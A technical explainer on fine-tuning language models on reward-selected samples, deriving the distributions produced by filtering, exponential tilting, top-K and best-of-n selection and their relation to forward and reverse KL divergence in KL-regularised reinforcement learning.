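# Fine-tuning language models on reward-selected samples, and its relation to reinforcement learning

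## Background: policies, rewards and the two directions of KL divergence

Fine-tuning on reward-selected samples is a family of methods for improving a language model with its own output. Developers draw many answers from the model, score them, and train the model further on the good ones. Reinforcement learning instead scores answers as the model produces them and adjusts the model's parameters to raise the expected score, often with a penalty for diverging from the starting model. Both are forms of post-training, which follows a model's initial training on large bodies of text. Lambert's (2026) textbook on post-training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, covers them in separate chapters. The two methods are closely related mathematically through the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

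### A model as a distribution over answers

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far, and a sampler draws one. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so an answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has probability 0.36. For a fixed prompt x, the model therefore defines a probability distribution over all possible answers y. In reinforcement learning this distribution is called a policy, written π(y|x). The base policy, π_0, is the model that generates the first samples, before any selection. The trained policy, π_θ, is the model whose parameters θ are adjusted during training.

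The last layer of a standard language model gives every token a probability above zero, so every possible answer, including every wrong one, has a positive probability. Dymetman (2026) assumes this property, known as full support, throughout the analysis in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*. Full support determines which of the calculations below have finite results.

### Rewards, checkers and training on examples

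A reward model is a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, r(x, y). Developers usually train it on human comparisons, in which people see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Training pushes the score of the chosen answer above the score of the other. In the common Bradley–Terry form, the probability that people prefer the first answer is 1/(1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)), where r₁ and r₂ are the two answers' scores. A one-point lead therefore corresponds to a probability of about 73%, and only differences between scores matter. The score is a proxy for what people want, and Lambert warns that training hard against a proxy tends to cause over-optimisation.

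Some tasks need only a checker that returns 1 for an acceptable answer and 0 for any other. A program can compare the final number in a solution with the known result, or run generated code against tests. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) uses Lean, a proof assistant that automatically verifies formal mathematical proofs. A model's validity is the share of its answers that the checker accepts.

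Supervised fine-tuning adjusts θ to maximize the sum of ln π_θ(y_i | x_i) over a set of example pairs (x_i, y_i), and needs no reward model or checker. This is maximum likelihood estimation, which looks for the parameters that make the observed examples most probable. Because of the logarithm, raising an example's probability from 0.001 to 0.002 increases the sum exactly as much as raising it from 0.4 to 0.8, and the sum falls without limit as any example's probability approaches zero. Every example has the same weight, whether its answer is brilliant or barely adequate.

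Developers sample several answers to each prompt from the base policy, score them, discard the poor ones, and run ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the rest. When a checker scores the answers, this is usually called rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which the blog post *Pre-training and RL as minimizing KL* (2025) describes as training on only the correct completions. Repeating the cycle, sampling each time from the newly trained model, is often called expert iteration, a name from game-playing programs in which a fast network learned to imitate the good moves found by a slow search. Best-of-n means drawing n answers and keeping the one with the highest reward; best-of-n distillation trains the model to produce in a single draw what would otherwise take n. A strict checker may reject every answer to a hard prompt, whereas best-of-n always keeps one, even if it is bad. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion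 Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025), which concerns a type of model common in image generation, nonetheless treats both as rejection sampling with different acceptance rules.

### KL divergence

Any comparison of these methods needs a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. For two distributions p and s over the same answers, the KL divergence is

KL(p || s) = Σ_y p(y) ln( p(y) / s(y) )

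The divergence is the average, over answers drawn from p, of the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's probability under p and its probability under s. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The divergence is never negative, and it equals zero only when the two distributions are identical. Swapping p and s can change the value, so the divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense.

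KL divergence is asymmetric, so it has two directions. Let q be the target distribution, which training tries to make the model π_θ match. Forward KL is KL(q || π_θ), an average over samples from the target. Reverse KL is KL(π_θ || q), an average over samples from the model. In *Lecture 10* of his post-training course, Lambert ties the direction to where the samples come from. Supervised fine-tuning uses a fixed dataset, and its loss is a forward KL plus a constant. Reinforcement learning uses the model's own samples. When its objective includes the usual KL penalty, it minimises a reverse KL to a version of the base policy that gives extra weight to high-reward answers.

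### A target with two peaks

Suppose a mathematics problem can be solved correctly by algebra or by geometry. The target distribution puts 49% of its probability on each method and 2% on wrong answers. The model cannot reproduce this mixture. It can either specialise in algebra or use both methods but give many wrong answers. Assume also that the relative probabilities within each of these three groups of answers are the same for the model and the target, so that only the group totals matter.

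| | Algebraic | Geometric | Wrong | Forward KL (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| Specialist model | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.58 | 0.63 |
| Spread model | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0.60 | 1.27 |

The forward KL of the specialist is 0.49 ln(0.49/0.98) + 0.49 ln(0.49/0.01) + 0.02 ln(0.02/0.01), which comes to −0.34 + 1.91 + 0.01 = 1.58. The middle term is large because the target produces geometric solutions about half the time and the specialist hardly ever does. For the spread model, the two correct methods contribute 0.66, because the model gives each of them less probability than the target does, and the wrong answers contribute −0.06, for a total of 0.60. The spread model therefore has the lower forward KL, even though half of its answers are wrong.

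Reverse KL ranks them in the opposite order. The specialist's largest term is 0.98 ln(0.98/0.49), or 0.68, and the two small groups bring its total down to 0.63. For the spread model, the wrong answers alone contribute 0.50 ln(0.50/0.02), or 1.61, because the model produces them 25 times as often as the target does.

Suppose the target is split evenly between the two methods, with no wrong answers, and the model's share of geometric solutions shrinks while everything else goes to algebra. Forward KL is 0.51 nats at a share of 10%, 1.61 at 1% and 2.76 at 0.1%, and each further tenfold cut adds about 1.15 nats, without limit. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) proves the general result that forward KL goes to infinity as the model's share of any region the target uses goes to zero. Reverse KL at the same three shares is 0.37, 0.64 and 0.69, and it approaches a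 limit of ln 2. Reverse KL therefore penalizes a missing peak, but only by a bounded amount. A model that perfectly imitates only a part of the target holding a share s of the probability has a reverse KL of −ln s.

Suppose instead that the model uses both methods equally but gets 5% of its answers wrong, while the target gets none wrong. Forward KL is only 0.05 nats, because it averages over the target's answers, which are never wrong. Reverse KL is infinite. Even if the target allowed one wrong answer in a million, reverse KL would be 0.49 nats, roughly ten times the forward figure. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) warns that, in methods that train on weighted samples, forward KL can be small even when the model puts too much probability on answers that are rare in the target.

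*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) states that reverse KL is finite only if the target gives positive probability to everything the model can produce. A language model can produce any text, so, as Dymetman stresses, its reverse KL to a target that excludes wrong answers is infinite however well it is trained. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty avoids this problem because its target gives wrong answers a small positive probability. Training on selected samples can aim directly at the target that excludes wrong answers, because forward KL stays finite there.

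In the literature, the behaviour of forward KL is called mass-covering and that of reverse KL mode-seeking. Neither is better in general. If a user takes a single answer and either method will do, the specialist in the table is right 99% of the time and the spread model 50%. But Kruszewski and colleagues point out that in formal mathematics, some hard theorems may be provable only by rare derivations. If the shares in the table carry over to a theorem that needs the geometric method, the probability that sixteen attempts include at least one geometric attempt is 15% for the specialist and 99% for the spread model.

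### Projection, and when the direction stops mattering

A projection is the member of a set of distributions that is closest to a given distribution, as measured by a stated divergence. When developers train a model, the set contains every distribution the model can represent, and the given distribution is the target. The set in the earlier example had two members. *Pre-training and RL as minimizing KL* uses an example with infinitely many, in which a single bell curve is fitted to a target made of two. If the target's peaks are at −3 and 3, each with standard deviation 1, the forward-KL projection matches the target's mean and variance, so it is centred on 0 with a standard deviation of about 3.2. Its density is highest at 0, where the target has almost none. The reverse-KL projection covers one peak and puts almost no probability on the other.

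Projection can also be used to choose the target before training starts. Among all distributions that produce only acceptable answers, the closest to the base policy is the base policy restricted to those answers, with their relative probabilities unchanged. Both Dymetman and *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) adopt this distribution as the ideal.

If the model can match the target exactly, both directions have the same best solution, because both divergences are zero at the target and nowhere else. *DRIFT* (2026) states this as a lemma but adds that models of finite capacity may not satisfy its condition. The two directions also nearly agree close to the target. For example, if the target is an even split between two outcomes, a model that gives them 52% and 48% has a divergence of 0.0008 nats in either direction. However, language models often cannot match the target exactly. Dymetman cites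 results in which even a simple checker defines a distribution that no model of the standard kind can represent. Researchers call a family of models misspecified when it lacks the target, and in that case the mass-covering and mode-seeking directions can have different best solutions.

A model can lose variety because of its target distribution as well as the direction of the KL divergence. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that under common settings, such as a weak penalty, the target already concentrates on a single high-reward region. A model that matched such a target perfectly would lose its variety under either direction of the divergence.

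Lambert calls it naive to conclude that supervised training on selected samples keeps more of the original model than reinforcement learning does, and cites as counterevidence a visual navigation experiment by Chu and colleagues (2025), in which the test switched from compass directions to left and right. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy under the changed rule from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning cut it to 1.3%. Lambert attributes the advantage of reinforcement learning in retaining old abilities to on-policy data, meaning samples from the current model. Training on selected samples doesn't fit neatly on either side of this comparison, because it uses the supervised loss but takes its examples from the model's own output. This leaves open what training on selected samples and reinforcement learning each keep of the original model.

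## Which distribution the selected samples follow

When developers keep only some of a model's answers, the kept answers follow a new distribution q, which is the target for the supervised training that comes next. For the common selection rules, a short formula gives q exactly.

Dymetman uses an example small enough to check each formula by hand. The base policy can give only five answers to a prompt, y1 to y5, with probabilities 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25. A checker accepts y1, y2 and y3 and rejects y4 and y5, so the base policy's validity is 50%.

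### Any acceptance rule reweights the base policy

Suppose a developer draws answers independently from π_0 and keeps each answer y with probability A(y), a number between 0 and 1. The probability of drawing y and then keeping it is π_0(y) A(y). The sum of this product over all answers is the acceptance rate, the overall chance of keeping a draw:

Z = Σ_y π_0(y) A(y)

By Bayes' rule, a kept answer equals y with probability

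q(y) = π_0(y) A(y) / Z

Selection multiplies the base policy by the acceptance probability A(y) and renormalises, so only the ratios between acceptance probabilities matter. Halving every A(y) leaves the selected distribution q unchanged but doubles the number of draws needed on average.

Many selection rules depend on the other answers in the batch, such as keeping the answer with the highest score. A(y) is then the probability of keeping y, averaged over those other answers. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* proves this general version for rules in which acceptance can depend on an answer's reward, its rank in the batch and how often the same answer appears there. Answers kept from the same batch are not independent, but each follows q, and so do the proportions in a pool built from many batches.

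The formula applies to each prompt separately. If a developer draws 100 answers to each of two prompts, with acceptance rates of 90% and 5%, the pooled dataset holds about 90 examples for the easy prompt and 5 for the hard one. A fixed threshold also shifts the mix of prompts towards easy ones, unless the developer caps the number of examples per prompt. Keeping the same number of answers for every prompt avoids this shift.

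The same formula links selection to reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty maximises the average reward minus β KL(q || π_0). If q can be any distribution, the best choice is the reward-tilted distribution, proportional to π_0(y) exp(r(y)/β). Replacing r(y) with the reshaped reward β ln A(y) gives π_0(y) A(y), the distribution of the kept answers. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* concludes that every acceptance rule of this kind exactly solves a KL-regularised reward problem, but for the reshaped reward rather than the original.

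This equivalence is a weak result on its own, because any reweighting of the base policy is the optimum for some reward, namely β times the logarithm of the weights. The useful part is the form of the reshaped reward for a particular selection rule, and how it differs from the score the developer meant to maximise.

### Sampling the exponential tilt exactly

One acceptance rule leaves the reward as it is. Let r_max be an upper limit on the reward, and keep each answer with probability

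A(y) = exp( (r(y) − r_max) / β )

Suppose each answer y sampled from π_0 is kept with probability exp((r(y) − r_max)/β), where r_max is the upper limit on the reward. An answer with reward r_max is always kept, and one whose reward is β lower is kept with probability 1/e, or about 37%. The factor exp(−r_max/β) is the same for every answer, so it cancels when the distribution is normalised. The kept answers therefore follow a distribution proportional to π_0(y) exp(r(y)/β), which is exactly the target of KL-regularised reinforcement learning.

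This is an instance of rejection sampling, a much older Monte Carlo method that *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes in general form. To sample from a target distribution q using draws from another distribution p, one needs a constant C such that q(y)/p(y) never exceeds C. Keeping each draw y with probability q(y)/(C p(y)) then yields exact samples from q. A suitable acceptance rule therefore exists for any target whose ratio to the base policy has an upper limit. Xiong and colleagues add that many papers use "rejection sampling" to mean best-of-n, a different procedure that generally produces a different distribution.

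In the example, suppose the reward is 1 for the three valid answers and 0 for the other two, and β is 0.5. The rule keeps every valid answer and keeps an invalid one with probability exp(−2), or 13.5%. The acceptance rate is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.135 = 0.568. The kept answers follow the distribution (0.18, 0.39, 0.32, 0.06, 0.06), and 88% of them are valid.

With a reward of 0 or 1, the tilt multiplies the odds of a valid answer by exp(1/β), regardless of the starting odds. The same β therefore has different effects on weak and strong models. To reach 90% validity, a base policy that starts at 10% needs its odds to rise 81-fold, from 1:9 to 9:1, which corresponds to a β of 0.23. One that starts at 50% needs a ninefold rise and a β of 0.46, and one that starts at 90% needs no tilt. Dymetman therefore suggests that developers specify the validity they want and calculate β from it.

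Exact sampling has two practical drawbacks. First, the developer discards almost every answer if nearly all of them score far below the limit. With β at 0.2, an answer whose reward is two points below the limit is kept about once in 22,000 draws. Second, r_max may be unknown. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, points out that most reward models end in a linear layer, so their scores have no upper bound. If a developer guesses a limit that is too low, every answer above it is kept with probability 1, and the procedure samples the tilt for a reward capped at the guessed limit.

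### The filtered distribution

A yes/no check is the simplest acceptance rule, with A(y) equal to 1 for accepted answers and 0 for the rest. The formula then gives the filtered distribution:

q_f(y) = π_0(y) / Z for accepted answers, and 0 for all others

Here Z is the base policy's validity on that prompt. In the example Z is 0.5, so each accepted answer doubles in probability and the filtered distribution is (0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0). Dividing by the same constant does not change the odds between two accepted answers, so the odds of y2 against y3 are 11 to 9 both before and after the filter.

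That this is the fully valid distribution closest to the base policy, as measured by KL(q || π_0), takes one line to prove. For any accepted answer, π_0(y) = Z q_f(y), so for any fully valid distribution q,

KL(q || π_0) = Σ_y q(y) ln( q(y) / (Z q_f(y)) ) = KL(q || q_f) − ln Z

−ln Z doesn't depend on q, and KL(q || q_f) is zero when q is the filtered distribution q_f and positive otherwise. The filtered distribution is therefore the unique minimizer, and −ln Z is the smallest possible KL divergence from the base model for a distribution that produces only valid samples.

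In the five-answer example, the filtered distribution's divergence from the base policy is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. A distribution that always returns y1 is also fully valid, but its divergence is ln 10, or 2.30 nats. The identity splits the 2.30 into the unavoidable 0.69 and a further 1.61 from dropping y2 and y3. Both distributions have an average checker score of 1, so that score alone gives no reason to choose the filtered one.

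The price depends heavily on how hard the prompt is. It is 0.11 nats for a base policy that is right 90% of the time, 2.3 nats at 10% and 6.9 nats at one in a thousand. Partial validity costs less. Dymetman gives the smallest divergence that reaches a validity of μ, when the base policy's own validity is Z:

μ ln(μ/Z) + (1 − μ) ln( (1 − μ)/(1 − Z) )

The exponential tilt attains this minimum. When Z is 0.5, reaching 88% validity requires a KL divergence of 0.33 nats, less than half of the 0.69 nats required for full validity.

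As β shrinks towards zero, the tilted distribution approaches the filtered one, because exp(−1/β) vanishes and the rule keeps fewer invalid answers. In the example, KL(q_f || tilt) is 0.127 nats at a β of 0.5 and 0.007 at 0.2. A filter and a KL-regularised objective with a very small β therefore have nearly the same ideal distribution, but Dymetman shows that optimising a real model towards each of them can give different results.

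Developers sometimes remove duplicates after filtering, which changes the distribution of the selected samples. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* treats this as another acceptance rule. If an accepted answer appears three times in a batch, each copy survives with probability one third, so the dataset contains each accepted answer once if it appeared at all. With ten draws per batch, the chance of appearing at least once is 65% for y1, 92% for y2 and 86% for y3. Renormalised, these figures give (0.27, 0.38, 0.35), which is flatter than the filtered distribution. With very large batches, all three valid answers would approach equal shares. The paper uses the rule in experiments on generating molecules, grouping candidates by molecular structure, to stop the model from collapsing onto a few of them. For long texts, exact repeats are rare and the rule has almost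 no effect, unless the developer uses a broader definition of duplicates, such as answers that share the same method.

### Keeping the top K of M

A reward model gives graded scores, so a developer who wants a predictable amount of data can rank M answers to a prompt and keep the best K. The reward quantile F(y), the probability that a random answer from the base policy scores no higher than y, is the right quantity for analysing this rule. An answer with F = 0.9 scores at least as high as 90% of the base policy's answers to that prompt.

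Assume for now that no two answers tie. An answer y competes with M − 1 others, and each of them beats it with probability 1 − F. It survives if at most K − 1 of them do. Summing over the number k of better answers gives

A(y) = Σ_{k=0}^{K−1} C(M−1, k) (1 − F)^k F^(M−1−k)

where C(M−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of M − 1. The rule always keeps K out of M, so the acceptance rate is K/M, and the density ratio q(y)/π_0(y) is A(y) multiplied by M/K. Setting K equal to M keeps everything and changes nothing.

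Batch size affects the strength of selection even when the share of discarded answers stays fixed. Keeping two out of four answers and keeping one out of two both discard half, but the density ratio is 2F²(3 − 2F) for two out of four and 2F for one out of two. An answer at the 10th percentile keeps 20% of its original probability under one-of-two selection and under 6% under two-of-four. The divergence from the base policy is 0.19 nats for one-of-two and 0.30 for two-of-four. With larger batches and the same kept share, the rule approaches a hard cut at the median, for which the divergence is ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

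For K = 1 the sum has a single term, F^(M−1), so the reshaped reward divided by β is (M − 1) ln F. The running text of *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* mistakenly gives M log F. The paper's general formula has the factor M − 1, and its worked example, which selects one answer out of two, gives log F rather than 2 log F.

### Best-of-n

Best-of-n is top-K selection with K = 1 and M = n. When no answers tie, its density ratio is

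q(y) / π_0(y) = n F(y)^(n−1)

With n = 4, the best possible answers become nearly four times as likely, median answers half as likely, and answers at the 10th percentile 1/250 as likely.

The divergence from the base policy follows from the same formula. If y comes from the base policy, its quantile is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, since by definition a share u of answers lies below quantile u. If y comes from best-of-n, its quantile has density n u^(n−1), for which the average of ln u is −1/n. The divergence is the average logarithm of the density ratio, so

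KL(best-of-n || π_0) = ln n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

This comes to 0.64 nats at n = 4 and 1.84 at n = 16. It grows with the logarithm of n, so each further nat requires about 2.7 times as many samples. The KL divergence in the opposite direction, KL(π_0 || best-of-n), is n − 1 − ln n according to Mroueh's list of bounds, or 1.6 nats at n = 4 and 12.2 at n = 16. It grows much faster because best-of-n almost never returns the poorer answers that make up much of the base policy's output.

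Language models produce discrete texts, so ties and repeated answers can occur. To handle them, arrange the answers along a line from 0 to 1 in order of reward, each taking up a length equal to its base probability. Drawing an answer amounts to choosing a random point on the line. Best-of-n amounts to choosing n points and taking the one furthest to the right, which lies below u with probability u^n. Let F_<(y) be the probability that a base-policy answer scores strictly lower than y. The chance that the rightmost point lands in y's segment is then

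q(y) = F(y)^n − F_<(y)^n

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves this formula for a finite set of answers with distinct rewards.

In the example, suppose a reward model ranks the five answers y4, y5, y1, y2, y3 from worst to best. Their quantiles are 0.25, 0.50, 0.60, 0.82 and 1. Best-of-2 raises the probability of y3 from 0.18 to 1 − 0.82² ≈ 0.33, and best-of-4 raises it to 1 − 0.82⁴ ≈ 0.55.

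| | y4 (invalid) | y5 (invalid) | y1 | y2 | y3 | Validity | KL from base (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 50% | 0 |
| Tilt by validity, β = 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 88% | 0.33 |
| Filtered | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 100% | 0.69 |
| Top 2 of 4 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 81% | 0.28 |
| Best-of-2 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 75% | 0.18 |
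| Best-of-4 | 0.004 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 94% | 0.61 |

The filter and the validity tilt keep the valid answers in their original proportions, but the ranking rules change them. Under best-of-4, y1 is less likely than in the base policy, although it is correct, because there is a 78% chance that at least one of the other three draws outranks it. Reaching 94% validity requires a divergence of only 0.46 nats, while best-of-4 has 0.61. The additional 0.15 comes from changing the relative probabilities of answers within the valid and invalid groups. Whether that change is useful depends on whether the ranking of the valid answers reflects real differences in quality.

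An arbitrary rule for breaking ties can have the same effect as a reward model's preference. Suppose the only score is the checker's 0 or 1, and the developer picks at random among tied answers. Best-of-4 then returns a valid answer 94% of the time, as before, but in the base policy's proportions, so y3 has a probability of 0.34. This distribution is exactly a validity tilt with a β of 0.37. If the code always prefers y3 to y2 and y2 to y1 when breaking ties, the result is the best-of-4 row of the table, with y3 at 0.55.

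### When the KL formula is only a bound

Beirami and colleagues prove that, for discrete answers, ln n − (n − 1)/n is an upper bound on the divergence of best-of-n, though many earlier papers treated it as exact. In the example, the true divergence is 0.18 nats at n = 2 and 0.61 at n = 4, while the formula gives 0.19 and 0.64. The gap widens with n because best-of-n puts almost all its probability on y3, and the divergence cannot exceed ln(1/0.18), or 1.71 nats. At n = 16 the true value is 1.53 and the formula gives 1.84.

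Beirami and colleagues show the formula failing in an even simpler case, where a model gives two answers with equal probability and one is better than the other. The true divergence never exceeds ln 2, while the formula's value grows without limit as n increases.

Mroueh explains the difference using the data processing inequality. Passing two random quantities through the same function cannot increase the KL divergence between them. Here the function maps a point on the line to an answer. When there are infinitely many answers, each with its own reward, and the reward's cumulative distribution is continuous and strictly increasing, this step loses no information and the formula is exact. When one answer occupies a stretch of the line, the function maps every point in that stretch to the same answer, and the divergence falls.

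For ordinary language-model output, the error is usually tiny. Beirami and colleagues show that if no answer has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With n = 16 and no answer more likely than one in a million, this bound is about 0.0005 nats. The error is small when the model rarely gives the same answer twice among the n draws. Long explanations easily meet this condition, but multiple-choice letters and one-word replies do not.

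### Best-of-n as a log-quantile reward

Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, whose method trains a model to match the best-of-n distribution under a mixture of both directions of KL, write the discrete formula in another form:

q(y) = π_0(y) × F(y)^(n−1) × Σ_{i=1}^{n} ( F_<(y) / F(y) )^(i−1)

The proof sorts the ways of selecting y by the position i at which y first appears among the n draws. Because y has not appeared yet, the i − 1 earlier draws must all score strictly lower, which has probability F_<(y)^(i−1). The n − i later draws must score no higher, which has probability F(y)^(n−i). Multiplying these by π_0(y) and summing over i gives the theorem. When no other answer shares y's reward, F − F_< is the probability of y, so the result equals F^n − F_<^n. Sessa and colleagues assume a strict ordering and allow any arbitrary order to break ties.

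The last factor corrects for repeated answers and lies between 1 and n. It equals 1 for the worst answer, which best-of-n returns only if all n draws produce it. For y3 in the example at n = 4, it is 1 + 0.82 + 0.67 + 0.55, or 3.04, and 0.18 × 3.04 gives the 0.55 in the table. If the model is very unlikely to repeat an answer and the answer isn't among the very worst, F and F_< are almost equal, so the factor is close to n and the formula reduces to nF^(n−1).

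Taking logarithms of the formula, and leaving out the correction, gives ln(q(y)/π_0(y)) = (n − 1) ln F(y) plus a constant. At the optimum of KL-regularised reinforcement learning, ln(q(y)/π_0(y)) is r(y)/β plus a constant. Without the correction, best-of-n is therefore exactly the optimum of a KL-regularised problem in which the reward is ln F(y), the logarithm of the quantile, and the penalty strength β is 1/(n − 1). Best-of-2 corresponds to a β of 1, best-of-4 to one third and best-of-16 to one fifteenth. To make the match exact for discrete answers, Sessa and colleagues add the logarithm of the correction factor, divided by n − 1, to the reward.

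This reading makes three properties of best-of-n easier to see. First, only the ranking of answers matters. Doubling every reward, or applying any other increasing function, leaves best-of-n unchanged, whereas doubling the rewards in the exponential tilt is equivalent to halving β. Second, best-of-n gives no more weight to an answer that wins by a large margin than to one that wins narrowly. Third, the log-quantile rises fastest at the bottom. Moving from the 25th percentile to the median raises it by 0.69, while moving from the 90th percentile to the top raises it by 0.11. Sessa and colleagues conclude that the reward pushes a model mainly to avoid bad answers.

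The quantile is also relative to one model and one prompt. If all of a base policy's answers to a question are poor, the best of them still has a quantile of 1, and best-of-n amplifies it as strongly as it would an excellent top answer to another question.

Because best-of-n optimises the log-quantile, it isn't optimal for the raw reward, but the shortfall is modest under common assumptions. Mroueh shows that if the base policy's rewards have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, no policy can raise the average reward by more than σ√(2 KL), where KL is the policy's KL divergence from the base policy. When the rewards are exactly normal, the exponential tilt reaches this limit. In that case, best-of-4 raises the average reward by 1.03σ, against a limit of 1.13σ at the same KL, and best-of-16 raises it by 1.77σ, against 1.92σ. Both achieve more than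 90% of the possible gain without needing a value for r_max or β.

Best-of-n also compares well with a hard threshold on the same scores. Beirami and colleagues show that a best-of-n answer beats a fresh base-policy answer with probability at most n/(n + 1), and exactly n/(n + 1) when there are no ties. At n = 4, that is 80%, with a KL divergence of 0.64 nats from the base policy. Keeping only the answers above the median gives a lower win rate, 75%, with a higher divergence, 0.69 nats.

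### How much selection can amplify an answer

Since no acceptance probability exceeds 1, the ratio q(y)/π_0(y) = A(y)/Z is at most 1/Z under every rule. For a yes/no filter, Z is the base policy's validity, and every accepted answer reaches the bound. For top-K selection, the acceptance rate is K/M, so the bound is M/K. For best-of-n, the bound is n. In the example, the filter doubles the probability of each of the three valid answers. Best-of-4 multiplies the probability of y3 by 3.04, less than the limit of 4, because y3 is common enough to appear more than once among the four draws.

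The limit of n applies to any procedure that returns one of n draws, however it chooses, because an answer with base probability p appears at least once among the draws with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is at most np. Mroueh's bound on the Rényi divergence, a family of measures that gives more weight to the largest ratios as its order increases, is consistent with this limit. For best-of-n, the bound tends to ln n, the logarithm of the limit, as the order goes to infinity.

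Filtering raises the probability of every accepted answer by the same factor, so the divergence from the base policy is the logarithm of that factor. For best-of-n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is almost one nat below ln n for large n, because only answers near the top have their probability raised by close to a factor of n.

There is no fixed limit on how much the filter can amplify correct answers. On a prompt that the base policy solves once in a thousand attempts, the filtered distribution makes correct answers a thousand times more likely, while best-of-16 makes them at most 16 times more likely. But under either rule, a developer who draws only 16 samples has a 1.6% chance of getting a correct answer at all. In the other 98.4% of cases, the filter yields no training example for that prompt and best-of-16 yields a wrong one. The thousandfold factor applies only to answers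 that survive the filter, and getting one takes about a thousand draws on average, unless earlier rounds of selection and training have made correct answers more common.

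## Why supervised training on selected samples minimises forward KL

Once selection has produced answers that follow the target distribution q, ordinary supervised fine-tuning on them minimises the forward KL, KL(q || π_θ). The two-line proof relies on conditions that real training runs often break.

### The cross-entropy identity

On answers drawn from q, the average supervised loss is the cross-entropy

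H(q, π_θ) = − Σ_y q(y) ln π_θ(y)

The entropy of q, written H(q), is the same sum with ln q(y) in place of ln π_θ(y). It measures how varied the target's answers are. Splitting the logarithm in the definition of KL divergence gives

KL(q || π_θ) = Σ_y q(y) ln q(y) − Σ_y q(y) ln π_θ(y) = H(q, π_θ) − H(q)

H(q) does not depend on θ, so the cross-entropy and the forward KL have the same gradient, and the same parameters minimise both.

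In the five-answer example, the filtered distribution (0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0) has an entropy of 1.05 nats. The base policy's cross-entropy on it is 1.74 nats, so training starts at a forward KL of 0.69 nats. This equals −ln Z, the divergence required for full validity, as derived in the previous section. A model that matched the target perfectly would still have a loss of 1.05 nats, because the prompt does not determine which of the three correct answers the next example contains.

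There are too many possible long answers to enumerate, so H(q) can't be computed and the loss alone doesn't show how close the model is to the target. With a yes/no filter, the remaining forward KL can still be estimated, because it starts at −ln Z and falls by the same amount as the loss. If Z is 0.5 on a prompt and the loss on fresh accepted answers has fallen by 0.60 nats per answer, about 0.09 nats of forward KL remain.

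Supervised training can minimise KL only in the forward direction. *Pre-training and RL as minimizing KL* includes a proof that forward KL is the only f-divergence a developer can minimise by gradient descent from target samples alone. An f-divergence has the form Σ_y π_θ(y) f(t), where t = q(y)/π_θ(y) and f is a convex function. The gradient of an f-divergence is an average over target samples of ∇ ln π_θ(y), multiplied by f(t)/t − f′(t). A developer cannot compute t from samples alone, so the multiplier has to be a constant. For forward KL, f(t) is t ln t and the multiplier is −1. For reverse KL, f(t) is −ln t and the multiplier is (1 − ln t)/t, which requires the target's probability for each answer.

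A developer who filters a model's own output knows each sample's probability under the target distribution, up to the constant Z, because it is the base policy's probability times the checker's verdict. Ordinary fine-tuning does not use this information.

### Two projections

The method consists of two projections. Selection finds the fully valid distribution q that minimises KL(q || π_0). Training then finds the model π_θ that minimises KL(q || π_θ). Both divergences have q as the first argument, but selection varies q while training varies the second argument, so the two steps project in opposite directions.

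*ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) applies the selection step to safety. The method samples answers from a reasoning model, keeps those that a separate safety classifier accepts, and fine-tunes the model on them. The paper shows that the total variation distance between the base policy and its filtered version (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) equals 1 − Z. Filtering can therefore change the average of any score between 0 and 1 by at most 1 − Z. If the classifier accepts 98% of the answers to a harmless mathematics question (Z = 0.98), the filtered policy's accuracy on that question differs from the base policy's by at most two percentage points. Any further loss of accuracy comes from the training step.

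The training step has an equally simple decomposition. Let V be the trained model's validity, and let π_θ⁺ be the trained model restricted to accepted answers. For an accepted answer, π_θ(y) = V π_θ⁺(y), so

KL(q_f || π_θ) = −ln V + KL(q_f || π_θ⁺)

The term −ln V is the part of the forward KL due to the wrong answers the model still gives. The other term measures how far the model's proportions among correct answers differ from those in the filtered distribution. Neither term can be negative, so V is at least exp(−KL). A model with a forward KL of 0.1 nats must be right at least 90% of the time, while one with a forward KL of 1 nat may be right only 37% of the time.

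A model that reproduces the best-of-4 distribution from the example gives valid answers 94% of the time, but its forward KL to the filtered distribution is 0.20 nats. Wrong answers account for 0.06 of this, and the altered proportions among correct answers, mainly the scarcity of y1, account for 0.14. A model with only 90% validity that kept the original proportions would have a lower forward KL, 0.11. The two terms have equal weight, so when a model cannot have both high validity and the original proportions, training minimises their sum. Reducing validity from 90% to 60% adds 0.41 nats, so it lowers forward KL whenever it removes more than 0.41 nats of distortion among the correct answers.

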